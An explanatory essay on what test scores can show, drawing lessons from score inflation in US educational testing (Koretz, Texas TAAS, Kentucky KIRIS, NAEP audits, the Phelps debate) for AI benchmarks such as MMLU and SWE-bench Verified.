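# When One Benchmark Becomes the Standard: Lessons from Educational Testing for AI

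## What a test score can tell you, and how one test becomes the standard

Educational tests and AI benchmarks both estimate an ability from performance on a limited set of tasks. School systems use tests to compare pupils, schools and states. AI developers, and the people who buy, regulate or study their products, compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring the answers. In each field a few instruments have come to dominate, and a single score has sometimes determined which schools faced sanctions or which model a company could advertise as the best. Education researchers have watched this happen for decades and found that scores on a dominant test can rise faster than the ability people use them to measure, which they call score inflation. AI benchmarks are newer, and educational measurement already has names for many of the problems they can have.

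### A sample of a domain

A state might give a mathematics test of 40 questions at the end of eighth grade, when pupils are about fourteen. That is a realistic length, since the part of the 2018 Massachusetts mathematics test that decided whether a pupil knew enough for a high school diploma had 42. A year of mathematics covers arithmetic, measurement, plane geometry, basic algebra and some statistics, and a teacher could write thousands of different questions on it. A pupil's answers to the 40 matter to parents and officials only as evidence of how the pupil would do on the thousands that weren't asked.

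A coding benchmark might have 500 tasks, the same number as SWE-bench Verified, which was for a time the standard coding benchmark. In each task, an AI model has to repair a fault in an existing program. People who read the scores usually want to know how well the model does software engineering, which also includes designing systems, reviewing colleagues' code and working out what a customer needs.

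Testing specialists have standard terms for these ideas, which the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), a US professional body, collects in its *Assessment Glossary*. The construct is the ability that the test-maker wants to measure, such as eighth-grade mathematics or software engineering. The domain is the whole range of tasks that make up the construct. An item is a single question or task, and a form is a set of items that serves as one version of the test. A state that writes 40 new questions every spring to the same plan produces a new form each year, while many AI benchmarks have had only one form.

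*Measuring Up* (2008), by the Harvard testing specialist Daniel Koretz, describes how test-makers choose items. The test-maker first decides what counts as eighth-grade mathematics, then how much weight each part deserves (does a pupil need the quadratic formula?), and records these decisions in a blueprint for the item-writers. Items that every pupil gets right, or every pupil gets wrong, don't help tell pupils apart, so most items have to be moderately difficult. Individual scores still depend partly on luck. If two test-makers pick different but equally hard items, the average over many pupils will hardly change, but individual pupils will score higher or lower depending on which items they happen to know.

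To estimate the size of that luck, suppose a pupil could answer 70 per cent of the whole domain and the test-maker drew n items from it at random. The standard error, roughly the typical gap between the pupil's score and the true 70 per cent, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / n). That is about 7 percentage points for 40 items and about 2 for 500 tasks. A real blueprint makes the error somewhat smaller than a random draw would, because it ensures that no topic is left out by chance.

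On this count the coding benchmark looks like the better instrument, and if chance were the only source of error it would be. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out what else has to hold. For a model f and a set of n items, each with an input xᵢ and a correct answer yᵢ, the benchmark yields an average error

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ is the rule for marking an answer. Users want the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average over every item that the same source could have produced. One can read the first as an estimate of the second on three conditions: the items are independent of the model, so that nobody used them to build it; they are independent draws from a single distribution; and there are enough of them. Five hundred tasks are enough for most purposes. Whether they are independent of the model is another matter, and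 a larger sample does nothing to repair a failure there. The standard error stays at 2 points however many of the tasks the developer trained on.

If all three conditions hold, the score supports a conclusion about further tasks from the same source, here the repair of similar faults in similar programs. A conclusion about software engineering requires further assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka write this as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measured performance M of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, yields the inference I. For the coding benchmark, A would have to include the claim that models good at repairing faults are about equally good at design and review. Evidence for that claim has to come from elsewhere, because the benchmark contains none.

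This is why specialists apply the word "valid" to a conclusion drawn from a score rather than to the test itself. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports that conclusion. Koretz gives the example of a well-made final exam in statistics, which may be good evidence that a student knows basic statistics but weak evidence about the student's knowledge of mathematics in general. Similarly, a score of 70 per cent on the coding benchmark might be a good reason for a company to choose one model over another for bug fixes, but very little help in deciding whether to leave an engineer's position unfilled.

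The choice of which material to test can make a large difference to results, even when nobody is trying to raise the score. *The Nation's Report Card*, from the National Assessment Governing Board, describes how the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests a representative sample of US fourth-, eighth- and twelfth-graders. The stakes are low because officials publish the results for groups such as states, so little happens to any pupil, teacher or school as a result. NAEP has two mathematics tests, a main one and one for long-term trends. *Koretz on What Educational Testing Tells Us*, an extract from Koretz's book at New Learning Online, reports that scores improved on both tests, but markedly faster on the main one. Koretz finds nothing necessarily wrong with either. The two tests sample mathematics differently, and pupils had improved more in some parts of it than in others.

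A test has high stakes when sanctions, pay, sales or publicity depend on the score. Koretz argued in Education Week (2008) that a test's small sample of the material is not a serious problem when stakes are low, because nobody has a reason to treat the tested material differently from the rest. High stakes give people that reason. He likes to compare a test to an opinion poll, and in an interview with Walsh (2017), *When Testing Takes Over*, he pointed out that a candidate does not win an election by persuading the few people the pollster calls. If a tutor stopped every pupil on the way into a mathematics test and explained the answers to its 40 questions, the questions would be as good as before, and the pupils would really know how to answer them. But the scores would no longer provide information about the rest of the year's work, and a pupil who listened carefully to the tutor would beat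 a better mathematician who did not.

### The parts of a benchmark

An AI benchmark has items, a scoring rule, a harness and a leaderboard. In the coding example, an item is a program, a written report of a fault in it, and automatic checks hidden from the model. The harness is the software, tools and instructions through which the model takes the benchmark. It gives the model the program and the report, lets it search files and run commands up to some limit of time or cost, and collects the altered program. The scoring rule counts the item as solved if the altered program passes the checks. The benchmark score is the percentage of items solved, and the leaderboard ranks models by this score.

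AI benchmarks closely resemble school tests in their items and scoring. The harness corresponds to what testing specialists call the conditions of administration, such as the time limit and whether pupils may use a calculator. A state sets these conditions for everyone, but AI developers have often chosen their own. The same model can score higher with better search tools or a second attempt at each task, so a benchmark score describes the model and the harness together.

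Older benchmarks also included a common training set, which Freiesleben and Zezulka list among the components of the classic design. Their example is MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits on which current methods reach about 99.87 per cent accuracy. Researchers trained their models on the same images and tested them on the same unseen ones. Today's language models have no common training set. Each developer gathers its own material, mostly from the internet, and outsiders seldom know what is in it.

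### Campbell, Goodhart and Strathern

Writers on schools and writers on AI both cite "Campbell's law" or "Goodhart's law" to explain problems with dominant tests. The two laws come from different fields and make different claims, though writers often treat them as the same.

Donald Campbell was an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate social programmes. In a paper of the mid-1970s he wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He was claiming both that the number becomes less accurate and that the work it measures gets worse. One of his examples shows both effects. Some American police departments came under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. Burglars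 caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, which raised the clearance rate but made sentencing less just. One researcher believed that the burglars had not committed some of the crimes they confessed to.

Campbell also had schools in mind. In Texarkana, private contractors taught children who had fallen behind and were paid according to the children's gains on an achievement test. The contractors turned out to be teaching the answers to items on the final test. They argued that the agreed goal was a higher score on that one test, and that they had delivered it. AI developers could make the same argument, but it fails because, as already noted, nobody had wanted the score for its own sake. Campbell thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators when teachers aimed at general competence, but lost this value once the scores became the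 aim. He acknowledged that most of his evidence was anecdotal.

Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England when the British authorities changed their methods of monetary control in 1971. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, Goodhart (1984) calls the experience troublesome. Bank economists had found a seemingly stable relation between the quantity of money, national income and interest rates, and the authorities relied on it, but it broke down within a few years. Other countries had similar trouble, and the breakdown tended to be worst for whichever definition of money the central bank had chosen as its guide. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart turned this into a half-joking law. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, give the original wording, which says that an observed regularity of this kind "will tend to collapse once pressure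 is placed upon it for control purposes". They add that Campbell arguably made the point first. Goodhart's claim concerns a relation between two quantities, which can collapse without any cheating, as when banks respond to new rules by legitimately competing harder for deposits.

Most people now quote Goodhart's law in a later wording by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She wrote it in a 1997 article on audit in British universities, and FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in a glossary for researchers, traces it to her remarks on examination performance. Her example was the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it distinguishes between them. The measure fails here because the results bunch together, which can happen even if every student has earned the grade.

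Strathern's version is the easiest to remember but the least accurate as a forecast. Campbell wrote of "more" and "more apt", and Goodhart of a tendency, but Strathern's slogan is absolute. Taken literally, it implies that any test with stakes is worthless, and one of the most heavily contested benchmarks in AI is a counterexample. ImageNet, a collection of photographs that models sort into categories, was the main target of computer-vision research for most of the 2010s. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that models which ranked higher on ImageNet also tended to rank higher on other image collections. Researchers built a deliberately dissimilar collection called ImageNot, trained the main designs of the period on it from scratch, and found that they ranked in the same order. The accuracy figures did not carry over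 from one collection to another. Even under heavy pressure, then, ImageNet scores remained good evidence that one design was better than another, though they were poor evidence that a design would be right nine times in ten. It is therefore useful to ask how much value a high-stakes test's scores have lost, and for which conclusions.

### How one test becomes the standard

The process usually starts when someone has to choose between things that are hard to compare. In the 1960s AI researchers promised their main American funder, the military research agency DARPA, that machines would soon translate languages and recognise objects. They did not deliver, and DARPA staff had no good way to judge whether any project was making progress. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the agency responded in the late 1980s by setting concrete problems, publishing data for building systems and scoring every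 system on data its builders had not seen. American colleges had similar trouble comparing applicants from thousands of high schools that graded by different standards. The SAT, an admission test that the College Board first gave in 1926, let colleges compare them by a single score.

Under the No Child Left Behind Act, which became law in 2002, Congress required states to test every pupil in reading and mathematics each year from third to eighth grade, and once in high school. Schools that received federal money for poor pupils faced escalating sanctions if they missed their targets for the share reaching proficiency. Each state chose its own test, which became the standard measure of its schools. Even with every pupil tested, the items were still a small sample of the curriculum, as they are in any such test, and schools now had a strong reason to study that sample. The policy writer Kevin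 Carey, quoted by the blogger Eduwonkette (2008), called it "silly" to allow for sampling error under the Act, since it tested all pupils while a poll questions only some voters, but he had in mind the sampling of pupils rather than items.

Once a test has been in use for some years, it is hard to replace because people rely on what has built up around it. A state that changes its mathematics test can no longer directly compare this year's eighth-graders with last year's. A college that drops the SAT can no longer use its records of how past applicants with a given score went on to perform. In machine learning, what builds up is mostly software and published comparisons. Hardt describes the large body of software built around ImageNet, which made each new experiment on it easier to run, and he cites a count of more than 15,000 papers with results on CIFAR-10, a much smaller image collection.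 A researcher who prefers another benchmark has to run all the older models on it before readers can interpret a new result.

Then people outside the original circle begin to rely on the score, and few of them know or care how the items were chosen. Scholarship programmes set SAT thresholds. Estate agents advertise houses by the test results of the local school. Freiesleben and Zezulka write that in machine learning, the case for a new method came to depend largely on beating the best previous score on a relevant benchmark. To adopt a better test, all of these users would now have to switch at once, and none of them gains by switching first. When Congress replaced No Child Left Behind in 2015, it loosened the sanctions but kept the annual tests. A standard test can still have a rival, though. American colleges have long accepted the ACT as an alternative to the SAT, with tables for converting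 between the two scores.

MMLU went through the same stages in about four years. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published it in 2020 as a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Language models could by then attempt almost any task, and buyers and journalists wanted one figure for general knowledge and reasoning. MMLU provided one, and a program could mark the answers in minutes. Each new model's announcement included an MMLU score, so the next developer could hardly leave it out. By the time of Hardt's essay, in early 2025, technology executives were reciting their companies' results on its 14,042 questions to shareholders, although the questions had not been chosen for that use.

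Developers have since moved on to harder question sets, such as Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA (graduate-level science questions), and to benchmarks that test models on practical tasks such as repairing software. None of these is quite the standard that MMLU was. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes new benchmarks for language models as appearing and falling "with clockwork regularity". A school test can serve as a standard for decades, so a history that took a generation in education has taken only a few years in AI.

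### Where pupils and models differ

The comparison between schools and AI has limits, and some of the differences make benchmark scores harder to trust than school test scores. A pupil who sees a stolen mathematics test may remember a dozen answers, but a language model can absorb thousands of test items and their solutions in training. This can happen unintentionally, because the training material and most benchmarks come from the internet. Statisticians had always advised locking test items away, but machine-learning researchers, as Hardt observes, put theirs online for anyone to download. As a result, it is often impossible to tell whether the model with the higher score is better or just, in his phrase, "crammed better for the test".

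Testing a model is also cheap. A pupil sits the state test once a year, but a developer can run a benchmark on every version of a model it trains and keep the version that scores best. If twenty versions have exactly equal ability and their scores on the 500-task benchmark vary independently with a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will on average be nearly 4 points above their mean by luck alone. Real versions of one model tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, which makes the effect smaller, but it always favours the developer.

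An AI company builds the model being tested and decides what it learns. The company often also chooses the harness, runs the benchmark and announces the result, and it has a commercial interest at each step. A school influences its pupils for only some hours a day, and a state agency or its contractor writes and marks the test. The nearest parallel in education is the Texarkana contractors, but even in their case an outside evaluator did the final evaluation and discovered what they had been teaching.

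In other ways, models are easier to test than children. Researchers who still have access to an old model can give it a new test years later, but they can't retest the eighth-graders of 2005 as eighth-graders. They can also even out preparation, which no school system could do. Hardt recommends training every model on the same task material just before the test, so that heavily prepared models lose most of their advantage over models that had no preparation.

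## School test gains that did not carry over to other tests

Since schools cannot even out preparation, researchers check schools' gains with an audit test, a second test of the same construct that pupils take under less pressure and that nobody has prepared them for. If pupils have become better at mathematics, much of the improvement should appear on any reasonable mathematics test. If it appears only on the test that carries rewards and penalties, there is reason to doubt that learning produced it. *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025) describes the comparison as a counterfactual about what people would have concluded from a lower-stakes test of the same domain. The usual audit test for American states is NAEP, which has reported state results since the 1990s. AI researchers make the same kind of comparison when they re-create a benchmark with new items.

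### Comparing two gains

Different tests rarely share a scale, so researchers convert gains to standard deviations, which measure how widely pupils' scores spread around their average. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.50 standard deviations moves the average pupil up to what was previously the 69th percentile. That is a large gain in education; for comparison, *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) cites Tennessee research that found a difference of about 0.25 standard deviations in third-grade reading between small and large classes.

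Suppose a state's eighth-grade mathematics average rises by 0.50 on its own high-stakes test over four years, and by 0.15 on the audit test. Write S for the average on the state test and A for the average on the audit test, with 1 and 2 for the first and last years. The gain left to explain is

(S₂ − S₁) − (A₂ − A₁) = 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35,

or 70 per cent of what the state announced. Rearranging the left side gives (S₂ − A₂) − (S₁ − A₁), which is the change in the gap between the two tests, so any gap that stays the same cancels out. If pupils never bother much with the audit test and always score 0.20 lower on it than they could, both A₁ and A₂ are 0.20 too low and the audit gain is still 0.15. Only something that changed between the first year and the last can account for the 0.35.

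Inflation is one such change, but a difference in content can have the same effect. Suppose pupils improve by 0.60 in number work and not at all in geometry. Scores will rise by roughly 0.45 on a state test that is three-quarters number work, and by roughly 0.30 on an audit test that is half number work. The gains differ by 0.15, even though the entire gain on the state test reflects real learning. Whether the 0.15 counts as inflation depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. A state that considers number work three times as important as geometry can justify using the 0.45, but an employer who takes the score to mean mathematics in general would overestimate the pupils' improvement. For this reason, Ho and Polikoff warn that diverging trends are not necessarily evidence of inflation until someone specifies the intended conclusion.

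Motivation can change as well. When a diploma starts to depend on the state test, pupils may try harder on it and score higher without having learned more. Or they may grow tired of tests that don't count, in which case the audit gain of 0.15 is smaller than their real improvement.

If weak pupils stop taking one test but keep taking another, the first test's average rises even if no pupil has improved. Some suspected this had happened with Kentucky's fourth-grade reading gain on NAEP between 1994 and 1998, because schools had excluded some pupils with disabilities. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that a researcher compared the excluded pupils with similar pupils who had taken the state's own reading test, and concluded that the gain was as large as officials had first reported.

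### Every state above average

The modern argument about score inflation began with John Jacob Cannell, a physician in West Virginia. Phelps tells the story in *The Source of Lake Wobegon*. Cannell was surprised that his state kept scoring above the national average on a commercial achievement test even though it did poorly by most other measures. He surveyed the other states and reported in 1987 that every state's elementary pupils were above the national average. People called this the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town in a radio comedy where "all the children are above average".

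The "national average" on such a test is the average score of the norm group, a national sample of pupils to whom the publisher first gives the test. If the norm group took the test seven years ago and pupils everywhere have improved since, every state can truthfully report scores above that average. Cannell listed outdated norms among the possible causes, but he mainly blamed cheating and lax security. School districts bought the tests ready-made and gave them to their own pupils, often using the same version year after year. Teachers could read the questions beforehand, and some districts marked the answers themselves.

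Robert Linn, Elizabeth Graue and Nancy Sanders followed up Cannell's report in 1990 by comparing the published trends with results from NAEP, whose questions schools did not see in advance. According to a paper from CRESST, a federally funded centre for research on testing, they concluded that state and district scores appeared to be rising faster than NAEP results supported. So outdated norms and real improvement could not fully explain the reported gains. But comparing dozens of local tests with one national test cannot show how much pupils in any particular place know, so researchers needed to give the same pupils both kinds of test.

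### A district takes its old test again

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied a large, poor, urban school district that took part on condition that they never name it. The district published its schools' results on a commercial multiple-choice test. Until the spring of 1986 it used one that the researchers call Test C, then it switched to a similar one, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 third-graders in 36 schools.

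The district reported scores as grade equivalents, in which 3.7 is the national average for the spring of third grade and each tenth is a month of schooling. In 1986 the median school scored 4.25 in mathematics on Test C. In 1987 the median on the new test was only 3.7, partly because pupils and teachers didn't know the test and partly because its norms were more recent and harder. By 1990 the median on the new test had risen to about 4.3, and anyone reading the published results would have thought the schools had recovered. But on Test C the pupils of 1990 scored only 3.83, four months behind the pupils of 1986. A difference in content cannot explain that drop, since the test was the same. A change in the pupils might have explained it, but the schools' ethnic make-up had hardly changed on average.

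Roughly 750 pupils took both tests in 1990. In mathematics, the median pupil was at the 67th national percentile on Test B and the 51st on Test C, after the researchers adjusted for the different ages of the tests' norms. On a bell curve, that is a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. The difference was about 0.3 in vocabulary but only 0.1 in reading, where Test B scores had barely risen since 1987. The adjustment was worth only a month or two of schooling in mathematics, so old norms, the most innocent explanation for the Lake Wobegon effect, made only a small difference in this district.

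The researchers also wrote their own test to match Test B in content, with both open-ended and multiple-choice questions. Open-ended questions are harder, so the researchers first calibrated the new test in two other districts to adjust for the difference. The district's pupils still scored 15 percentile points lower on it than on Test B in mathematics, and 7 points lower in reading.

The gap between the two tests varied widely among schools. In mathematics, one school scored more than three years lower on Test C than on Test B, and five of the 36 scored at least a year lower, while another five did slightly better on Test C. A parent who used Test B to choose between two schools could easily have picked the one that did worse on Test C. The results covered one grade in one district, and the researchers called them preliminary.

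### Kentucky and Texas

In the 1990s whole states began to attach consequences to their own tests. Kentucky introduced one called KIRIS, and *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers* (White, 1997) reports gains in every subject at elementary, middle and high schools, with the largest in reading and mathematics. Koretz and Sheila Barron's 1998 RAND study, *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, examined how far such gains reflected real learning, and Klein and colleagues cite it as having found score inflation. When Koretz, Barron and colleagues surveyed Kentucky's teachers for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (1996), the teachers gave test preparation and familiarity with the test far more credit for the early gains than they gave improved knowledge. This is more persuasive than most survey evidence because teachers had good reason to say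 the opposite. However, Kentucky's fourth-grade reading gain on NAEP remained after the check on excluded pupils, so some of its pupils were learning more, even if KIRIS exaggerated the gains.

The most celebrated gains were in Texas, where pupils had to pass the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) to graduate from high school. The scores also affected teachers' and principals' evaluations, and sometimes their pay. Scores rose so fast that admirers spoke of a "Texas miracle". Klein and colleagues compared these gains with those on NAEP. Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth-graders gained 0.31 standard deviations in reading on the TAAS, but 0.13 on NAEP. Black and Hispanic pupils gained more on the TAAS, up to 0.49, while pupils of colour together gained 0.15 on NAEP. The difference is about the same as in the invented example above. NAEP reading scores also rose across the country in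 those years, so the Texas programme may have contributed little even to the smaller gains.

In fourth-grade mathematics, however, NAEP scores in Texas rose by between 0.25 and 0.43 standard deviations from 1992 to 1996, depending on the group, much more than the national improvement. The TAAS gains were larger still, but a good part of the improvement they showed was real.

The gap between white and black pupils in fourth-grade reading also differed between the two tests. On NAEP it was a full standard deviation in 1998 and had widened slightly since 1994, while on the TAAS it was about half as large and shrinking quickly. Klein and colleagues suggest that the TAAS may have been too easy to measure further progress by strong pupils, which would have narrowed the gap artificially. But that would also have held down the average gain on the TAAS, so it cannot explain why that gain was so large.

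Their most striking evidence comes from 20 Texas schools, where about 2,000 fifth-graders took the TAAS and, a few weeks later, three other tests. Among individual pupils, TAAS mathematics scores had a correlation of 0.46 with scores on an open-ended mathematics test, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relation. Correlations normally increase when researchers compare school averages instead of pupils, because much of the luck in individual scores averages out. The correlations among the three other tests did increase, to between 0.71 and 0.88, but the correlation between TAAS mathematics and the other mathematics test fell to 0.02, which means the schools' averages on the two tests had almost no relation. One would expect this if some schools drilled their pupils for the TAAS much harder than others did. Klein and colleagues are reluctant to generalise from the result because they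 had not chosen the 20 schools to represent Texas.

Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* replied that pupils naturally improved more on the TAAS than on NAEP, because the TAAS followed the Texas curriculum and NAEP did not. This argument is fair up to a point. Klein and colleagues had asked how different reading and mathematics could be in Texas from the rest of the country, but they admitted that they had not compared the two tests item by item. Koretz (2005), in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, argues more generally that matching a test to the curriculum is sensible but does not protect it from inflation. In a passage from his later book, which Eduwonkette (2008) quotes in *Why We Should Care About Test Score Inflation*, he explains that focusing on material someone considers valuable is better than wasting time, but the effect on scores also depends on the importance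 of what teachers drop to make room for it.

### Gains that did carry over

The best evidence that high-stakes testing can produce real learning comes from studies that measure success with NAEP, which inflation of state test scores cannot affect. Some states already held schools accountable for test scores when No Child Left Behind required every state to do so. Economists could therefore compare how NAEP trends changed in those states and in states where the policy was new. Ho and Polikoff review two such studies. Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob found that the Act raised elementary mathematics scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Manyee Wong and colleagues found a similar effect in elementary mathematics, a significant effect in middle-school mathematics, and a marginal one in elementary reading.

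A quarter of a standard deviation is as much as the small classes in Tennessee achieved. But when the National Research Council reviewed incentive programmes in 2011, it described the effects on low-stakes tests as generally small and, for a number of programmes, effectively zero. Ho and Polikoff reply that much of the positive evidence came after that review, and that even 0.2 standard deviations is not small, particularly if pupils gain it several years in a row.

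David Deming and colleagues followed pupils from Texas high schools in the 1990s into adulthood, covering the same state and decade as the TAAS gains that Klein and colleagues doubted. Schools at risk of a "Low Performing" label raised their scores, and their pupils were more likely to go to college and finish it, and earned more at age 25. In higher-performing schools the effect was negative, which Deming and colleagues attribute to schools moving weak pupils into categories, such as special education, that exempted them from the test. The same programme can therefore inflate scores and still benefit pupils. If a state reports a gain of 0.50 and NAEP shows 0.25, its pupils have learned a good deal, though only half as much as the state reported.

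### Is the cause high stakes or lax security?

Richard Phelps, who has worked in test development, accepts that score inflation is real and common but denies that high stakes cause it. He blames lax security, which lets teachers see the test questions in advance or cheat outright, and he accuses Koretz and his colleagues of distracting the country from a cheating scandal.

Phelps (2017), in *The “Teaching to the Test” Family of Fallacies*, points out that federal courts had ruled against Florida when it used an off-the-shelf test to deny pupils their diplomas, because the test did not match what the schools taught. After that, states could not attach such consequences to the kind of test that Cannell surveyed. With one exception, in Texas, the scores had no legal consequences, so nobody kept the tests secure, and scores rose anyway. Phelps also went back to Cannell's data and found no sign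 that states with high-stakes programmes had more score inflation than others. Inflation was highest in states whose pupils had traditionally done badly.

Phelps then points to high-stakes tests with tight security. The SAT, the ACT and professional licensing exams change their items often and have outsiders supervise them, and he knows of no evidence that their scores have become inflated. In *Dan Koretz's Big Con*, a review of a later book by Koretz, he adds Chile's university entrance test, for which the testing agency trains and pays 25,000 supervisors. He writes that every high-stakes test Koretz has found to be inflated also had lax security. A comment in Nonpartisan Education Review, which has published much of Phelps's work, adds that decades of experiments on coaching show only modest effects, far too small to explain the inflation Koretz describes.

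Phelps also rejects using low-stakes tests to audit high-stakes scores. He argues that pupils have no reason to try on a test that doesn't count, so the low-stakes scores are less reliable. He denies that a modern state test is a small sample of the curriculum, because when he wrote such tests, his team included at least one item for every standard the state had set.

Phelps is largely right about Cannell's tests. The disagreement is partly over what counts as high stakes, since the researchers of the 1980s included newspaper coverage and Phelps includes only consequences set out in law or regulations. But Phelps also says that superintendents used rising scores to advertise their own management, which gave them a motive to raise scores even if the tests weren't high stakes by his definition. Cannell's survey therefore shows that publicity and an unguarded test are enough to inflate scores,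 but Koretz's side should not cite it as evidence that sanctions make inflation worse.

The results from the district that changed its test are harder for Phelps to explain. Koretz and colleagues had foreseen both of his explanations, and a few weeks after the district's own testing they gave about 135 pupils a parallel form of Test B, with different items but the same design. These pupils should have done much worse on the new form if teachers had taught the actual items or altered the answer sheets, and worse if they did not try when a test didn't count. Their scores were within one month of schooling, or two percentile points, of their scores on the district's test. Practice on the earlier form may have helped them a little, but for Phelps to be right, it would have had to offset the effects of leaked items, cheating and low effort almost exactly. The pupils had evidently learned to do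 well on tests built like Test B, and most of that advantage disappeared on a test built differently. They were only eight or nine years old, though, and older pupils may care less about a test that doesn't count.

The evidence on test security in Texas is mixed. The state used new items every year and released the old ones, so teachers could not simply drill the questions that would appear. But teachers gave the test to their own pupils, and there were documented cases of cheating. In Chicago, which also put pressure on its schools, Jacob and Steven Levitt searched test results for suspicious patterns and estimated that about 5 per cent of teachers had probably cheated. If 5 per cent of Texas teachers had done the same, each would have had to raise their class's scores by 3.6 standard deviations to produce the excess gain of 0.18 among white fourth-graders, which is close to impossible.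 Such a search will miss careful cheats, but Phelps's explanation would require a great many of them.

His complaint about effort does not fit well with his other claims. He agrees that NAEP has tight security and lists it among the tests without inflation, so his only objection to using it as an audit is that pupils don't try. But as the arithmetic showed, low effort does not affect gains if it stays constant. To explain the gap between state and NAEP gains, pupils would have to care less about NAEP each year, and specifically in the states where state scores rose fastest. NAEP scores also rose when No Child Left Behind took effect, which could hardly have happened if the test did not measure learning.

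The SAT and the licensing examinations are weaker evidence than Phelps thinks. An average score that does not rise may still be inflated if real ability fell or weaker candidates began taking the test, and only an audit test could show whether it is. Even if he is right that their scores are sound, these tests change their items frequently, and Koretz's theory also implies that teachers find it harder to inflate a test they cannot predict. Ho and Polikoff cite an analysis of 138 pairs of state standards and tests that found some parts of the standards went untested year after year, which contradicts the claim that state tests cover everything. Even a test with an item for every standard contains only one of the many possible items for each.

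Phelps explains Cannell's results well, and he reasonably warns against blaming subtle forms of preparation for the other results before checking for theft. But he has not explained the 1991 district's results. Lax security and high stakes are also not really rival causes, because high stakes give people a reason to raise scores by whatever means security allows.

### No standard rate of inflation

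Officials could correct for overstated progress by subtracting a fixed amount only if every high-stakes test overstated it equally. The table shows results from several studies that compared state tests with NAEP, expressed in standard deviations per two years. The last column reflects all causes of the difference in trends, not only score inflation.

| Where and when | Subject and grade | State test gain | NAEP gain | Difference | Reported by |
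|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four states, 1992–2003 | Mathematics | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.08 | Ho and Polikoff |
| Four states, 1992–2003 | Reading | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 | Ho and Polikoff |
| Texas, 1994–98 | Fourth-grade reading, white pupils | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.09 | Klein and colleagues |
| 26 states, 2003–05 | Average of reported trends | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.09 | Ho and Polikoff |
| New York, 2005–09 | Eighth-grade mathematics | over 0.25 | under 0.05 | over 0.20 | Ho and Polikoff |

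The differences outside New York are surprisingly similar, but newer evidence gives reason to doubt that 0.08 or 0.09 is the normal rate. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared 628 pairs of two-year trends between 2009 and 2024, from states that had kept their tests unchanged, leaving out the pandemic years. State tests rose faster than NAEP by an average of 0.045. The difference was practically zero between 2011 and 2013, and 0.055 between 2017 and 2019. The researchers do not claim that all of it is inflation.

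There is also no dependable pattern by subject. Koretz and colleagues expected and found larger discrepancies in mathematics than in reading, as Linn's group had found before them. In the data from 2009 to 2024, however, the average difference was, if anything, slightly larger in reading (0.046 in fourth grade and 0.050 in eighth grade) than in mathematics (0.040 and 0.044). In Texas, results differed even within mathematics. Fourth graders made a large real gain, while eighth graders' NAEP scores rose only slightly more than in the country as a whole, although both grades took the same state's test under the same rules.

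Even a single state is difficult to judge over a short period. NAEP typically samples about 1,750 pupils per state in each subject and grade, and its two-year change for one state has a typical error of 0.044, which is as large as the average difference researchers are looking for. Researchers could easily use NAEP to detect inflation in New York, where state test scores rose by at least 0.40 more than NAEP scores in four years. Over two years, they could not use it to distinguish a state with average inflation from a state with none.

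The study by reardon and colleagues also shows that subtracting the average difference of 0.045 from each state's gain would make the gains right on average. But a typical state's corrected gain would still differ from its real change on NAEP by 0.079, more than the correction itself. Some of that error may come from the way states link one year's form to the next, but most states' scores would remain too high or too low by an amount nobody could know without an audit.

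## How preparing for a school test raises scores without raising learning

An audit can show that a state's scores have risen more than its pupils' ability, but not what teachers did to cause this. *Toward a framework for validating gains under high-stakes conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) classified the ways of preparing pupils for a test by their likely effects on score gains, and Koretz later listed seven such ways.

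| Response | What the teacher does | Test score | Ability across the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching more | Gives the subject more hours | Rises | Rises, up to a point |
| Working harder | Puts in more effort and asks more of pupils | Rises | Rises, unless the workload becomes excessive |
| Teaching better | Finds a better curriculum or method | Rises | Rises |
| Reallocation | Moves time from rarely tested topics to topics that earn points | Rises | May rise, stay level or fall |
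| Alignment | Moves time to match official standards and the test built on them | Rises | May rise, stay level or fall |
| Coaching | Drills incidental features, such as format and recurring question styles | Usually rises | Usually changes little |
| Cheating | Supplies or alters answers | Rises | Does not rise |

Supporters of high-stakes testing hope it will lead to more teaching, harder work and better methods. Gains from these should also appear on other tests and outside school, though Koretz has some reservations and doubts, for example, that taking away young children's recess does any good. Cheating is plainly bad, but reallocation, alignment and coaching can each produce real gains, inflated scores or some of both, so most arguments about "teaching to the test" are about these three.

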